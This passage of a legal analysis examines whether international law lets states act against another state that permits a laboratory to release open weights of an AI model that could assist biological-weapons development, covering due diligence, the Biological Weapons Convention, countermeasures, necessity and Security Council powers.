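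R would answer that the duty belongs to environmental law. The General Assembly had asked about the climate, and the court described a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court rejected the view that this duty covers only direct cross-border damage, but that ruling extends the duty to the atmosphere, not to software. The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities cover only harm from an activity's "physical consequences". Publishing a file has no harmful physical consequences until somebody acts on the model's output. A could reply that the environmental duty grew out of the general principle in *Corfu Channel*, and that it would be odd if R had to protect A's rivers from a paper mill but not A's population from an epidemic.

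Even if the duty applies, there is no agreement on how much care it requires. The court called the standard for climate change stringent because reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body, have put the risk beyond dispute. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which expert delegations from 30 countries contributed. It discusses the risks of open weights, but there is no accepted threshold at which a government must block a release. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. R may also have had no part in developing whatever standards exist. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that the G7 members take part in all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states take part in none.

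R could then say that it had read the evaluation, weighed the danger against the benefits of openness and reached a different conclusion. Those benefits are real, though hard to measure. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, and recorded a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues warn that there is little direct evidence yet of what open-weight models add to the economy. For most models, a court would probably leave this judgment to the government. It should defer less when the possible harm is a pandemic, because the court's own test requires more care when the harm is more severe.

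Due diligence is the best general argument for A, B and C. It addresses their objection to R's carelessness, and it applies whether the laboratory is public or private. But the case law concerns pollution rather than publication, and a court that accepted the argument would have to decide for itself how dangerous a model must be before a state has to prevent its release.

### Harm done by someone else

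A weight release causes harm only when a third party chooses to misuse the model, so the releasing state will argue that the third party, rather than the state, is responsible.

*Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, makes a version of this argument. It assigns responsibility for deliberate misuse to users, for permissions to the companies that build products on the model, and for testing and the decision to release to the developer. The essay is a policy proposal, not an account of the law. It also gives R only limited support, because the author accepts that the release of a catastrophic model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

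Legally, too, a state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm that a third party chose to cause. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran when militants seized it. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that the legal link between a state's conduct and the harm depends largely on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. On this view, attackers who exploit a well-known weakness in an AI system that a state has deployed do not break the link. Marques was writing about states' own cyber operations, so the argument applies to R only by analogy. The analogy is a good one because users routinely strip the safeguards from open models, and R's evaluators have described what this model could do without them.

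The third party's involvement is a greater obstacle when A seeks compensation. The International Court of Justice explained in the climate opinion that a state can be responsible without having caused any damage, but that a claimant seeking reparation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Other causes do not rule out such a link, but a court may not presume it. A would first have to prove that the attackers used R's model rather than another, which may be impossible if they ran it on their own machines. A would then have to show that the attack would not have happened if R had acted properly, and R would point to the other models the attackers could have used.

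In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. But the court awarded Bosnia no compensation, because nobody had shown that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to prevent it. A might likewise win a declaration that R broke the law but receive no compensation.

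### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deals with the harm that R's evaluators fear, and almost every state has joined it. In Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce or acquire biological agents that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to use them. In Article III, they promise not to transfer these "to any recipient whatsoever", and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" others to make or acquire them. In Article IV, they promise to prohibit and prevent such activity on their territory.

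If the laboratory is an organ of R, A has a serious argument under Article III. R would itself be publishing a tool it knows gives material help with biological weapons, and the words "in any way" are broad enough to include technical advice. An expert who answered a weapon-maker's questions would be assisting, and the model does much the same for everyone who downloads it.

The full text is less favourable to A. The ban on transfers applies to every recipient but covers only the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery listed in Article I, and a general-purpose language model is none of these. The ban on assistance covers more kinds of help, but it mentions only help to a "State, group of States or international organizations", whereas the danger in R's case is a terrorist group or a lone individual. The parties have tried to close this gap at their review conferences by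 agreeing that Article III covers recipients at the "international, national or sub-national levels". This supports A's reading, though R could answer that the phrase concerns transfers and does not change the clause on assistance.

R would also argue that assistance means helping someone in particular, or at least knowing what they intend to do. On this view, publishing for the whole world is not assistance merely because some readers may be dangerous, since that is also true of publishing a microbiology textbook. Article X also favours R because it gives the parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. Scientists have published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA. Critics called both publications reckless, but governments do not seem to have treated either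 as a breach of the convention.

In a similar case in 2012, the Netherlands required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A state can therefore treat a scientific paper as a dangerous export, but the Dutch authorities relied on European export rules, and they granted the licence.

If the laboratory is private, A has to rely mainly on Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges R to stop people under its jurisdiction from making biological weapons, and the laboratory is not making any. A could argue that R cannot effectively prevent weapons-making at home while it lets everyone there download an expert AI assistant, but this would turn a ban on weapons into a duty to control knowledge, which few governments would accept. A would have a much stronger claim under the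 convention if the model had been trained specifically to make pathogens deadlier, particularly if R's own institute had built it. Security Council resolutions may impose further duties on R concerning terrorists and other non-state groups.

### The right to life, precaution and freedom of expression

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. Their argument concerns the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They do not discuss weight release in particular, but most of their reasoning would apply to R's model.

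One argument that releasing weights breaches international law starts from the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and several regional treaties protect. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must also take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, has said that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) it considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running waste sites and reservoirs, and it expects states to license and supervise them.

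Druzin and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. On this view, R could not excuse its inaction by saying that experts disagree about how much the model would help a terrorist.

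Precaution is the weaker part of the argument, as the article's own footnotes indicate. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law, and at least one scholar the article cites confines it to the environment. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in deciding how much care to take, which makes it part of due diligence rather than a separate duty. The court had earlier refused in *Pulp Mills* to let precaution reverse the burden of proof, so R would not have to prove that its model was safe.

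Critics of precaution also point out that restrictions harm people. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that regulating AI now would sacrifice certain benefits to avoid speculative harms. They respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is potentially catastrophic and its probability can't be estimated. This response has some force against R, since missing a month of downloads is a small loss compared with an epidemic, but it has less if A wants R to keep the model closed permanently.

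A further obstacle is that the covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the people whom A wants to protect live in A. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious environmental damage to people abroad if the damage originates in its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), when it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over their emissions. Under the climate opinion, the answer depends on the wording of each treaty. A could avoid the problem by arguing that R is endangering its own residents, who are as exposed to a new pathogen as anyone else.

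R can cite human rights in its defence. The covenant also protects the freedom to impart information "of all kinds", and another covenant of 1966 requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. Whether model weights count as information is not settled. They are numbers that hardly anyone can read, but researchers study them, and American appeal judges have treated computer code as speech. Even if weights count, the first covenant allows restrictions that are provided for by law and necessary for national security, public order or public health. A ban on releasing one model could well meet that test if it were based on a published evaluation and open to challenge in court, but a ban on all open weights could not. Freedom of expression therefore limits what A, B and C may reasonably demand of R, but it does not give R a right to publish this model.

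### When the duty is owed to every state

Before anyone has misused the model, nobody knows who the victim will be. A, B and C may all be at risk, but they cannot show that they are in more danger than any other state. If R owes its duty only to the states it actually harms, all three may have to wait for an attack before they can complain. They would not have to wait if the duty is an obligation erga omnes, one owed to all states together.

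Under Article 48 of the ILC Articles, any state may hold another responsible for breaching such an obligation, even if it has not been harmed itself. The International Court of Justice explained that an unharmed state may demand that the wrongdoer stop, promise not to repeat the breach and compensate the victims, but may not claim compensation for itself. Whether it may also take countermeasures is disputed.

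The court decided in the climate opinion that the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system is owed to all states. It reasoned that every state has an interest in protecting shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It also noted that the climate treaties, which nearly all states have joined, call climate change a common concern of humankind. A could argue that a duty to protect against engineered pandemics is also owed to all states, since a contagious disease can reach any country. R would answer that a danger to many states does not by itself create a duty owed to all of them. If a factory could poison any one of five neighbours, its home state would normally owe a separate duty to each. No widely ratified treaty describes the release of AI models as a common concern.

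A, B and C are in a better position if they can rely on a treaty that protects a shared interest. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although The Gambia was not a victim, because every party had an interest in seeing the others comply. The same reasoning probably applies to the Biological Weapons Convention. A, B and C would then be entitled to bring a claim under that convention, but they would find it harder to show that R had breached it than that R had been careless.

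### Facts that would strengthen the claim

On the facts given, A, B and C have a respectable argument that R failed to exercise due diligence, but they could not be confident of winning. Several additional facts would strengthen their case.

An agreed international standard would be the most useful to A, for example a threshold of biological capability above which governments had promised not to allow open release. It would not have to be a treaty, because under the climate opinion, non-binding standards can influence what due diligence requires. R might also have bound itself through its own public statements. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the court held France to its public statements that it would stop testing bombs in the atmosphere. If R's president had clearly promised other governments that R would never allow the release of a model like this one, and R had meant the promise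 to be binding, A could rely on it.

R's position would be weak if its own safety agency had confirmed the danger and a minister had suppressed the report, or if criminals had already used the laboratory's previous model in an attack. It would be stronger if independent experts had reviewed the evaluation and disagreed with it. The laboratory's precautions would also count. A government could cite Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi's training data as evidence of care, even though the released model kept much of its hacking ability.

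The case could depend on how the model compares with others. *Responsibility follows control* proposes that a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm that much easier. Neither condition is part of international law, but a court deciding what was reasonable would probably consider similar questions. If a comparable model is already available for download elsewhere, R's restraint would achieve little. If A lets its own companies publish comparable models, it can hardly argue that R's conduct falls below the standard states expect of one another.

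A, B and C can create some of this evidence during the 30 days by sending R the full evaluation, offering to let R's scientists repeat the tests, and asking in writing for an assessment and a short delay. If R agrees, they may no longer need a legal claim. If R refuses without looking at the evaluation, it will struggle to argue later that it took reasonable care.

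## Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

In the case of a weight release, State A might have two excuses for breaking an obligation it owes State R. One is the countermeasure, which requires a prior wrong by R, and the other is the plea of necessity, which does not. A would need one of these excuses to suspend a treaty, to freeze R's reserves if immunity covers them or, on the French view of sovereignty, to enter the laboratory's computers.

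### Two disputes about countermeasures

In 1978 Pan American World Airways wanted to fly from the US west coast to Paris through London, where passengers would change to a smaller aircraft. France said its air agreement with the United States did not allow the change and stopped the service. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators in *Air Services* (1978) decided that Pan Am had been entitled to change aircraft and that the American response was lawful, although it was harsher than the French ban. In reasoning reproduced in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, they considered both the two airlines' losses and the principle at stake, which mattered to the United States because it had made similar agreements with many other countries. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, had "serious doubts" that the response was proportionate.

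The other leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing the danger to the environment, and Czechoslovakia then built a substitute on its own territory and diverted most of the river into it in October 1992. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It also held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because although Czechoslovakia was responding to a real breach, depriving Hungary of its fair share of a shared river was disproportionate.

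Articles 49 to 52 of the ILC Articles set these conditions for a countermeasure:

- The target must have committed an internationally wrongful act that injured the state taking the countermeasure.
- The aim must be to make the target stop the breach or repair the damage.
- The responding state may suspend only obligations it owes to the target. It must do so temporarily and, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume them.
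- The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question.
- The measure must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, other peremptory norms (rules that no state may set aside) or the inviolability of diplomats.
- The responding state must first call on the target to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving this notice.

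Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, finds little dispute about the right to take countermeasures but a good deal about the conditions, especially the last one. A's main obstacle, however, is the first condition.

### Before publication

During the 30 days, R may not yet have committed a breach that A can answer with countermeasures. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Czechoslovakia had spent almost a year building a substitute dam, but it could have abandoned the works until October 1992, so the court dated the breach from the actual damming of the river. In its commentary to the ILC Articles, the International Law Commission (2007) concludes that preparation is not a breach if it does not "predetermine the final decision".

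On that test, training the model, announcing a release date, and loading the files onto a server that is not yet open to the public are all preparation, because the laboratory can cancel at any time. A would have a better argument if the laboratory had already sent encrypted copies around the world and given the password to outsiders with instructions to publish it on day 30. The laboratory would then have already made the final decision, because it could no longer be sure of stopping the release.

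The laboratory's announcement of its plans does not help A much either. In many domestic legal systems, someone who learns that the other party will not perform a contract can treat it as broken straight away. The International Law Commission sees no equivalent in international law, with a partial exception for treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that repudiates a treaty without justification commits a material breach, even if its performance is not yet due. If A and R had a treaty against dangerous releases and R renounced it on day 1, A could suspend that treaty. Suspending it would do little good, since the treaty's only value to A was R's promise.

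### After publication

Once the weights are public, A may have breached an obligation, but it is less clear what a countermeasure could achieve. Canada's breach in the *Trail Smelter* case continued for as long as the fumes did, and a neighbour can always demand that a state turn off a smelter. The International Law Commission contrasts this kind of continuing breach with the breach of a duty to prevent the publication of information. The latter may not continue after publication, because "the whole point of the obligation" may by then have gone.

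A could reply that the download page, at least in the first days, is more like a smelter that keeps polluting than a secret that has already leaked. Few people have the equipment to run a very large model, and each day the page stays up brings new users who would not have looked for a copy elsewhere. A countermeasure to get the page taken down would then have a proper aim. The argument weakens as copies spread, and it probably fails once several large hosting sites in other countries offer the same files.

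A may also use countermeasures to obtain reparation. But R cannot restore the earlier situation, and A may have no damage to claim compensation for until somebody misuses the model. Until then, A could seek only an apology or a promise about future models. The International Law Commission thinks it highly unlikely that a state could properly use countermeasures to extract an apology from a wrongdoer that had already stopped and offered compensation, and says similar considerations apply to promises not to repeat the wrong. A could fairly reply that an apology is usually symbolic, but that a promise may be the only remedy that protects anyone, because a laboratory that has released one dangerous model is probably training the next. Even so, suspending a minor agreement would be legally safer for A than freezing R's reserves.

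### Carelessness as a continuing breach

A's best answer to the timing problem is that R breaches its duty of due diligence by doing nothing during the 30 days. Each day of inaction would then be part of a continuing breach, and A could take countermeasures to make R examine the model, a purpose that Article 49 allows.

The climate opinion supports this argument, but the International Court of Justice's Srebrenica judgment weighs against it. The court held in that case that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns of a serious risk, but breaches that duty only if genocide takes place. If R's duty works the same way, and the event R must prevent is harm to people in A rather than the release itself, R may not be in breach even on the day after publication.

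A can partly reconcile these rulings by separating R's duty to prevent harm from its procedural duties to assess the model and consult the states at risk. R breaches the duty to prevent harm only once harm occurs, but it can breach the procedural duties earlier. *Pulp Mills* supports this division, since the only breach the court found there was procedural.

Dividing the duty lets A enforce part of it before day 30, but only in limited ways. A's response must be proportionate to R's failure to investigate, which is a far smaller wrong than causing an epidemic. R also needs a reasonable time to act, so a countermeasure on day 2 would be premature. If R studies the model carefully, consults A and then lets the release go ahead, it has arguably met its procedural duties. Under Article 53, A must then end its countermeasures once R has also repaired any injury, even if the release continues.

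A also takes the legal risk if it acts on this theory. According to the International Law Commission, an honest belief in a breach is not enough to justify countermeasures. The arbitrators in *Air Services* remarked that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others, which might suggest otherwise, but the Commission points out that France had in fact broken the agreement. If a court later decided that due diligence does not extend to AI models, A's good faith might at most reduce its responsibility, according to suggestions that Dias mentions.

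### Which measures would be lawful

If A can show a breach, it could suspend an aviation treaty because of a software release, since a countermeasure does not have to concern the same subject as the wrong. A countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate, though, if it concerns the same or a closely related obligation. Suspending an agreement to share supercomputers or research data with R would be easier to defend than closing A's airspace to R's airlines.

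It is harder to say what the measure should be proportionate to, because A has suffered no measurable loss before an attack. Under *Air Services*, the importance of the principle also counts in A's favour, and Article 51 of the ILC Articles takes account of the gravity of the wrong. A could therefore do more if a ministry's own laboratory published the model after reading the evaluation than if R had merely been slow to regulate a company. According to Chatham House, the United States, Ireland and Japan would also consider how much pressure is needed to make the target comply, which would allow a harsher response to a stubborn government. The Commission chose the stricter test, which ties the response to the injury. This seems the better rule here, because A's fears could otherwise justify almost anything.

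A temporary freeze of R's reserves is at least reversible. Confiscating them is much harder to justify, although some writers have defended it in Russia's case, arguing that a state could later repay what it took. Article 49 requires reversibility only "as far as possible", but permanently taking R's money over a model that nobody has yet misused would look like punishment.

Other treaties may rule out further options. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and defended the tax as a way to make the United States honour its promises on sugar under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In the resulting World Trade Organization case, as *Countermeasures* records, the European Communities questioned whether a member can excuse a breach of WTO rules as a countermeasure at all, and the panel rejected Mexico's defence on other grounds. American sweetener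 companies also brought an investment claim, and in 2007 the arbitrators held that the tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pressed the United States without impairing the protection it had promised to investors. If an investment treaty covers a subsidiary of R's laboratory in A, A can expect a similar claim if it seizes the subsidiary's property.

A cyber operation against the laboratory may not fit Article 49, which refers to measures that "induce" the wrongdoer to comply, because blocking the upload directly imposes the result A wants. Dias argues that direct action can still qualify, since all countermeasures are coercive and it is often unclear whether a measure forces a state to act or acts in its place. If that is right, A should choose a method it can undo. Encrypting the weights and keeping the key would be easier to defend than deleting the only copy, which might destroy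 work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A must also keep the operation from disrupting hospitals or other services, because a countermeasure does not excuse violations of fundamental human rights.

A countermeasure against R does not excuse A's breach of obligations it owes to other states. If a company in State D hosts a copy of the weights, A cannot break into the company's servers as a countermeasure unless D has itself committed a wrong.

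The procedural conditions are not very demanding in this case. A has 30 days, and a public demand on day 1 that R examine and delay the release would give R enough notice. The United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica consider even this notice unnecessary in some urgent cyber cases, since a warning may let the target hide its systems. Chatham House finds too little state practice to support this exception and notes that a general protest can satisfy the requirement without revealing the planned operation.

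If both A and R have accepted the jurisdiction of a court, A can ask the court for an interim order to pause the release while the case proceeds. Such orders can be quick. In *LaGrand* (1999), the International Court of Justice took one day to order the United States to do what it could to postpone a German citizen's execution, though Arizona still executed him. Under Article 52, A must suspend its countermeasures while a court that can make binding decisions is considering the dispute, but only if the wrong has ceased and R is taking part in good faith.

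### Which states may take countermeasures

Only an injured state has a settled right to take countermeasures. Under Article 42 of the ILC Articles, a state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually. If the wrongdoer owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, a state is injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every state bound by the duty, as when one party to a disarmament treaty secretly rearms.

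Before anyone misuses the model, A, B and C are in the same position as every other state. They would have difficulty relying on the disarmament example, which concerns treaties that each party keeps because the others do. The Biological Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty, but a careless release by R does not give other governments a reason to build biological weapons. If R owes each state a separate duty not to endanger it, A would be injured, provided that creating the danger is enough to breach that duty.

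If criminals used the model to shut down B's hospitals, B would then be specially affected and could take countermeasures if it could prove that R's breach caused the harm. Friendship with B would not give A and C the same right. The Chatham House study finds no rule that lets an injured state lend its right to others. A and C could still give B money or intelligence for its own lawful countermeasures, as long as this broke no duty they owed R.

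### Collective countermeasures since 2001

One of the main unsettled questions in this field is whether states that are not individually injured may take countermeasures to defend a common interest. In 2000 James Crawford, who was leading the Commission's work on state responsibility, proposed a rule to allow this. Many governments objected. Israel argued that the rule would compete with existing ways of responding to serious breaches but lack their coordination and balance, and the United Kingdom warned that it could destabilise treaties. The Commission dropped the proposed rule. Article 54 provides only that the chapter on countermeasures does not prejudice any right such states may have to take "lawful measures", without specifying whether these include countermeasures.

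States had already done this. In 1998 several European governments banned Yugoslav airlines because of the repression in Kosovo, although their aviation treaties required notice. Britain at first intended to give the 12 months' notice its treaty required, but then imposed the ban at once, saying that President Milošević had forfeited his government's right to notice "on moral and political grounds". The International Law Commission listed the bans among its examples but concluded that practice was sparse and involved few states.

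State practice has grown considerably since then. Western governments froze Syrian and Libyan assets in response to repression, and the European Union banned Belarusian airlines after Belarus forced down a passenger aircraft in 2021. The EU, the G7 and several other countries imposed the largest set of measures after Russia invaded Ukraine, including asset freezes, flight bans and restrictions on trade and investment. Most of these governments were not themselves under attack. Norway also suspended a road transport agreement with Belarus because Belarus supported the invasion.

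These episodes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a customary rule requires states to act in the belief that the law permits their actions. Governments may have regarded their trade restrictions as retorsion or as covered by a security exception, and some think that an asset freeze needs no excuse either. The United States cited a fundamental change of circumstances when it suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The EU has come closer to claiming the right. Its diplomatic service concluded in a research paper that the sanctions on Russia were collective countermeasures, and the member states' governments then added a passage to the sanctions decision that seems to accept this. France, which took part in the sanctions, rejects describing them as countermeasures.

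The debate about cyber operations has led governments to state more openly whether they accept collective countermeasures, meaning countermeasures by states that are not directly injured. Chatham House counted four governments in favour by May 2024. Estonia and Costa Rica support a fairly broad right to help an injured state, while Ireland and Poland emphasise violations of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression. Canada has not found enough practice to support collective countermeasures in cyberspace, and France says international law does not allow them. Denmark, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are open to the idea to varying degrees. Russia, China, Iran and Brazil still oppose it. The study concludes that the law is moving towards accepting collective countermeasures but has not yet done so.

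Supporters make the strong practical argument that if a government massacres its own citizens, no other state may be injured, so a rule limited to injured states would leave nobody able to respond. It also seems strange that a state may use force to defend an ally from an armed attack but may not suspend a trade agreement to help an ally that has suffered a lesser wrong. Opponents reply that powerful states would decide for themselves which duties protect the whole world and who had broken them. It is also difficult to keep the combined response proportionate when 30 governments each impose their own measures.

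Even governments that accept the right might not accept its use against State R. The measures since 2001 mostly responded to aggression, atrocities or other grave breaches, and in many cases the underlying rule was clear. R has at most been careless, in breach of a duty that no court has yet applied to AI, and it is doubtful that R owes this duty to all states. To justify their measures as collective countermeasures, A, B and C would have to show that R had breached a duty, that R owed it to all states, and that non-injured states may enforce it in this way.

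### The conditions of necessity

The plea of necessity lets A avoid all three arguments, but it is meant for emergencies. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas, where it had no jurisdiction, because hunters were about to wipe out the herd. It called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a lasting arrangement with Britain. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Britain stressed the extreme danger and the failure of everything else it had tried but gave no legal justification, and no state protested.

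Some lawyers doubted that the plea of necessity existed, until the International Court of Justice accepted it as customary law in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, a state may not invoke necessity "unless" it meets the conditions. The Commission chose this negative wording to show how exceptional the plea is. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the plea as a defence for a state that can protect itself only by breaking an obligation to a "less imperilled" state.

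Courts have been fairly generous about what counts as an essential interest. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the court accepted that Hungary's natural environment was one, but it did not accept that the peril was imminent. A distant danger can be imminent, the court said, if it is already certain and inevitable, but the damage Hungary feared was both distant and uncertain. Hungary also had alternatives. It feared that one of the dams would harm Budapest's drinking water, but the court said Hungary could have treated the water, even if this cost more. Finally, Hungary had helped to bring about the situation, which would have defeated the plea by itself.

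Other states have also failed to meet the requirement that the breach be their only option. Guinea arrested a tanker in 1997 for selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast and argued that it had to protect its customs revenue. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled in 1999 that Guinea had other means of protecting that revenue. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice was not convinced that the chosen route was the only way to protect Israelis from attack.

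The plea occasionally succeeds. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, foreign investors sued it over its emergency measures. The arbitrators in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected necessity because the government had other options and its own policies had contributed to the crisis. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal considered the same crisis and excused Argentina from liability for about 17 months. A government that relies on necessity therefore can't be confident that a tribunal will accept the plea.

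### Necessity before and after a release

Before the release, necessity suits A's purpose better than countermeasures do, because the plea concerns prevention. Protecting civilians from a pandemic is an essential interest. Germany and the Netherlands have said that a state may rely on necessity for a cyber operation in narrow circumstances, so A would not be the first government to take this view.

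The measure must, however, avert the danger. Suspending an aviation treaty would only put pressure on R, which R might resist. Blocking the laboratory's upload for a few weeks would directly prevent the release, at least temporarily. A therefore has a better case under necessity for the cyber operation than for most economic sanctions. A would have to restore access as soon as the emergency ended.

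A would have most trouble showing an imminent peril. The release is 30 days away, but the attack A fears may come in a year or never. The International Law Commission requires a peril that is objectively established and "not merely apprehended as possible". A's best answer is that the release is the last point at which anyone can prevent the danger. Russia reasoned in much the same way in 1893, when it acted because the hunting season was about to open, without waiting for the seal herd to disappear. But Russia could be fairly sure that the hunters would kill seals, while A has much less reason to be sure that someone will use the model to start an epidemic.

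The plea could still succeed. The Commission accepts expert disagreement and uncertainty about the future, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A single evaluation would probably not establish it. State A would have a much stronger case if several independent teams had shown that people without special training could use the model to carry out the hardest steps in making a pathogen, and if known groups were already trying to do so.

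A must also show that it had no lawful alternative, however costly. R would answer, much as the court answered Hungary about its water, that A could patch its software, make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. A could reply that it can't do all this in 30 days and that none of it would reliably stop a new disease. But A would first have to try the obvious steps, such as asking R for a delay, offering to pay for one and going to the Security Council. If equally capable weights were already available elsewhere, blocking this release would not protect A, and the plea would fail.

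The remaining conditions are easier to meet. A short delay is unlikely to seriously impair an essential interest of R, though permanently destroying a model on which R's government or economy depended might. A could lose the plea if it had contributed substantially to the danger, for example by funding the model's training or supplying the pathogen data. Selling the laboratory ordinary chips years earlier would probably be too remote a contribution.

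After the release, A could not take countermeasures against State D, which hosts a copy but has done nothing wrong. A could in principle plead necessity for disabling D's server, but this would make sense only in the first hours, when the server might hold one of very few copies. Once there are thousands, removing one would not avert the harm.

Even if the plea succeeds, A may have to pay compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on necessity must compensate others for their material losses, and Hungary accepted in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that it would have to. A could reasonably be expected to compensate D's hosting company, and perhaps R's laboratory, for the cost of a delay that A imposed for its own protection. Offering to do so in advance would also help A argue that it had weighed their interests.

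### Why necessity does not excuse force

Article 26 of the ILC Articles prevents a state from using necessity to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression as such a norm. A minority of writers think this leaves room for necessity to excuse some uses of force. *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* (2021) traces their argument to the Commission's 1980 report, which left it unclear whether the whole ban on force is peremptory or only the ban on aggression. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, necessity might excuse a small, precise strike on a laboratory.

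The Commission's later commentary largely rules out this argument. It explains that Article 25 does not cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and it singles out the rules on force. The UN Charter already sets out when a state may use force in an emergency, and another exception, which each government would apply to itself, would undo much of the ban. The *Torrey Canyon* is not a useful precedent for A either, because Britain bombed an abandoned ship on the high seas, not a building in another country.

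A cyber operation that made the laboratory's cooling system fail and started a fire would face the same objection as a missile. For either, A would need the Security Council's authority or a valid claim of self-defence.

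## What the Security Council could order and whether it would

The Security Council can authorise an air strike on a laboratory and other acts that neither countermeasures nor a plea of necessity can excuse. It can also order every UN member to impose sanctions on State R, even if R has broken no rule. No other ground would give A, B and C as much legal power. But a resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and one of the five permanent members is R's ally.

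### From a finding to an order

Before the Security Council can use its coercive powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must make a finding under Article 39. Of the findings that article allows, only a threat to the peace could fit R's case, since nobody has attacked anyone. The Charter does not define the phrase, because its drafters left that judgment to the Council.

Article 40 suits the 30-day notice period. Before deciding on anything harsher, the Council may call on the states concerned to accept provisional measures that do not affect their legal rights. It could tell R to delay the release for 90 days while outside experts repeat the evaluation, and R could comply without admitting any duty to do so.

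Under Article 41 the Council could then order an embargo on AI chips, freeze the laboratory's money and ban its directors from travelling. It could also require all states to take down copies of the weights. That order would bind State D, where a company hosts a copy, even though A cannot lawfully take countermeasures against D.

Article 42 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to use force. The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no government ever signed the necessary agreement. Instead the Council authorises willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". In November 1990, for example, it authorised force against Iraq if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January. The Council has never clearly authorised a strike on a weapons programme or a software company.

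Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution normally binds states if it "decides" that they shall do something, but not if it "urges" them to do it. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. Libya, for example, refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, relying on a 1971 aviation convention that let it try them itself. In 1992 the International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya with an interim order, because the Council had by then demanded that it surrender the men, and its duty to obey appeared to override the convention.

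A Council order would therefore remove most of the treaty problems A faces when acting alone. R could not rely on an aviation or investment treaty to escape measures the Council had ordered. The GATT has a separate exception for action members take to meet their Charter obligations on peace and security, so A would not have to prove an emergency in international relations. Article 103 mentions only agreements, but most lawyers think Council decisions also override ordinary customary law, such as the immunity of central-bank reserves.

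### Why R need not have broken a rule

Countermeasures fail, or nearly fail, against R because A cannot easily identify which duty R broke, when it did so or which state it injured. The Security Council can act under Article 39 without establishing any of these, because the article concerns danger rather than fault. The Charter's drafters wanted the Council to work more like a police force than a court, and police can close a dangerous road before anyone has committed an offence.

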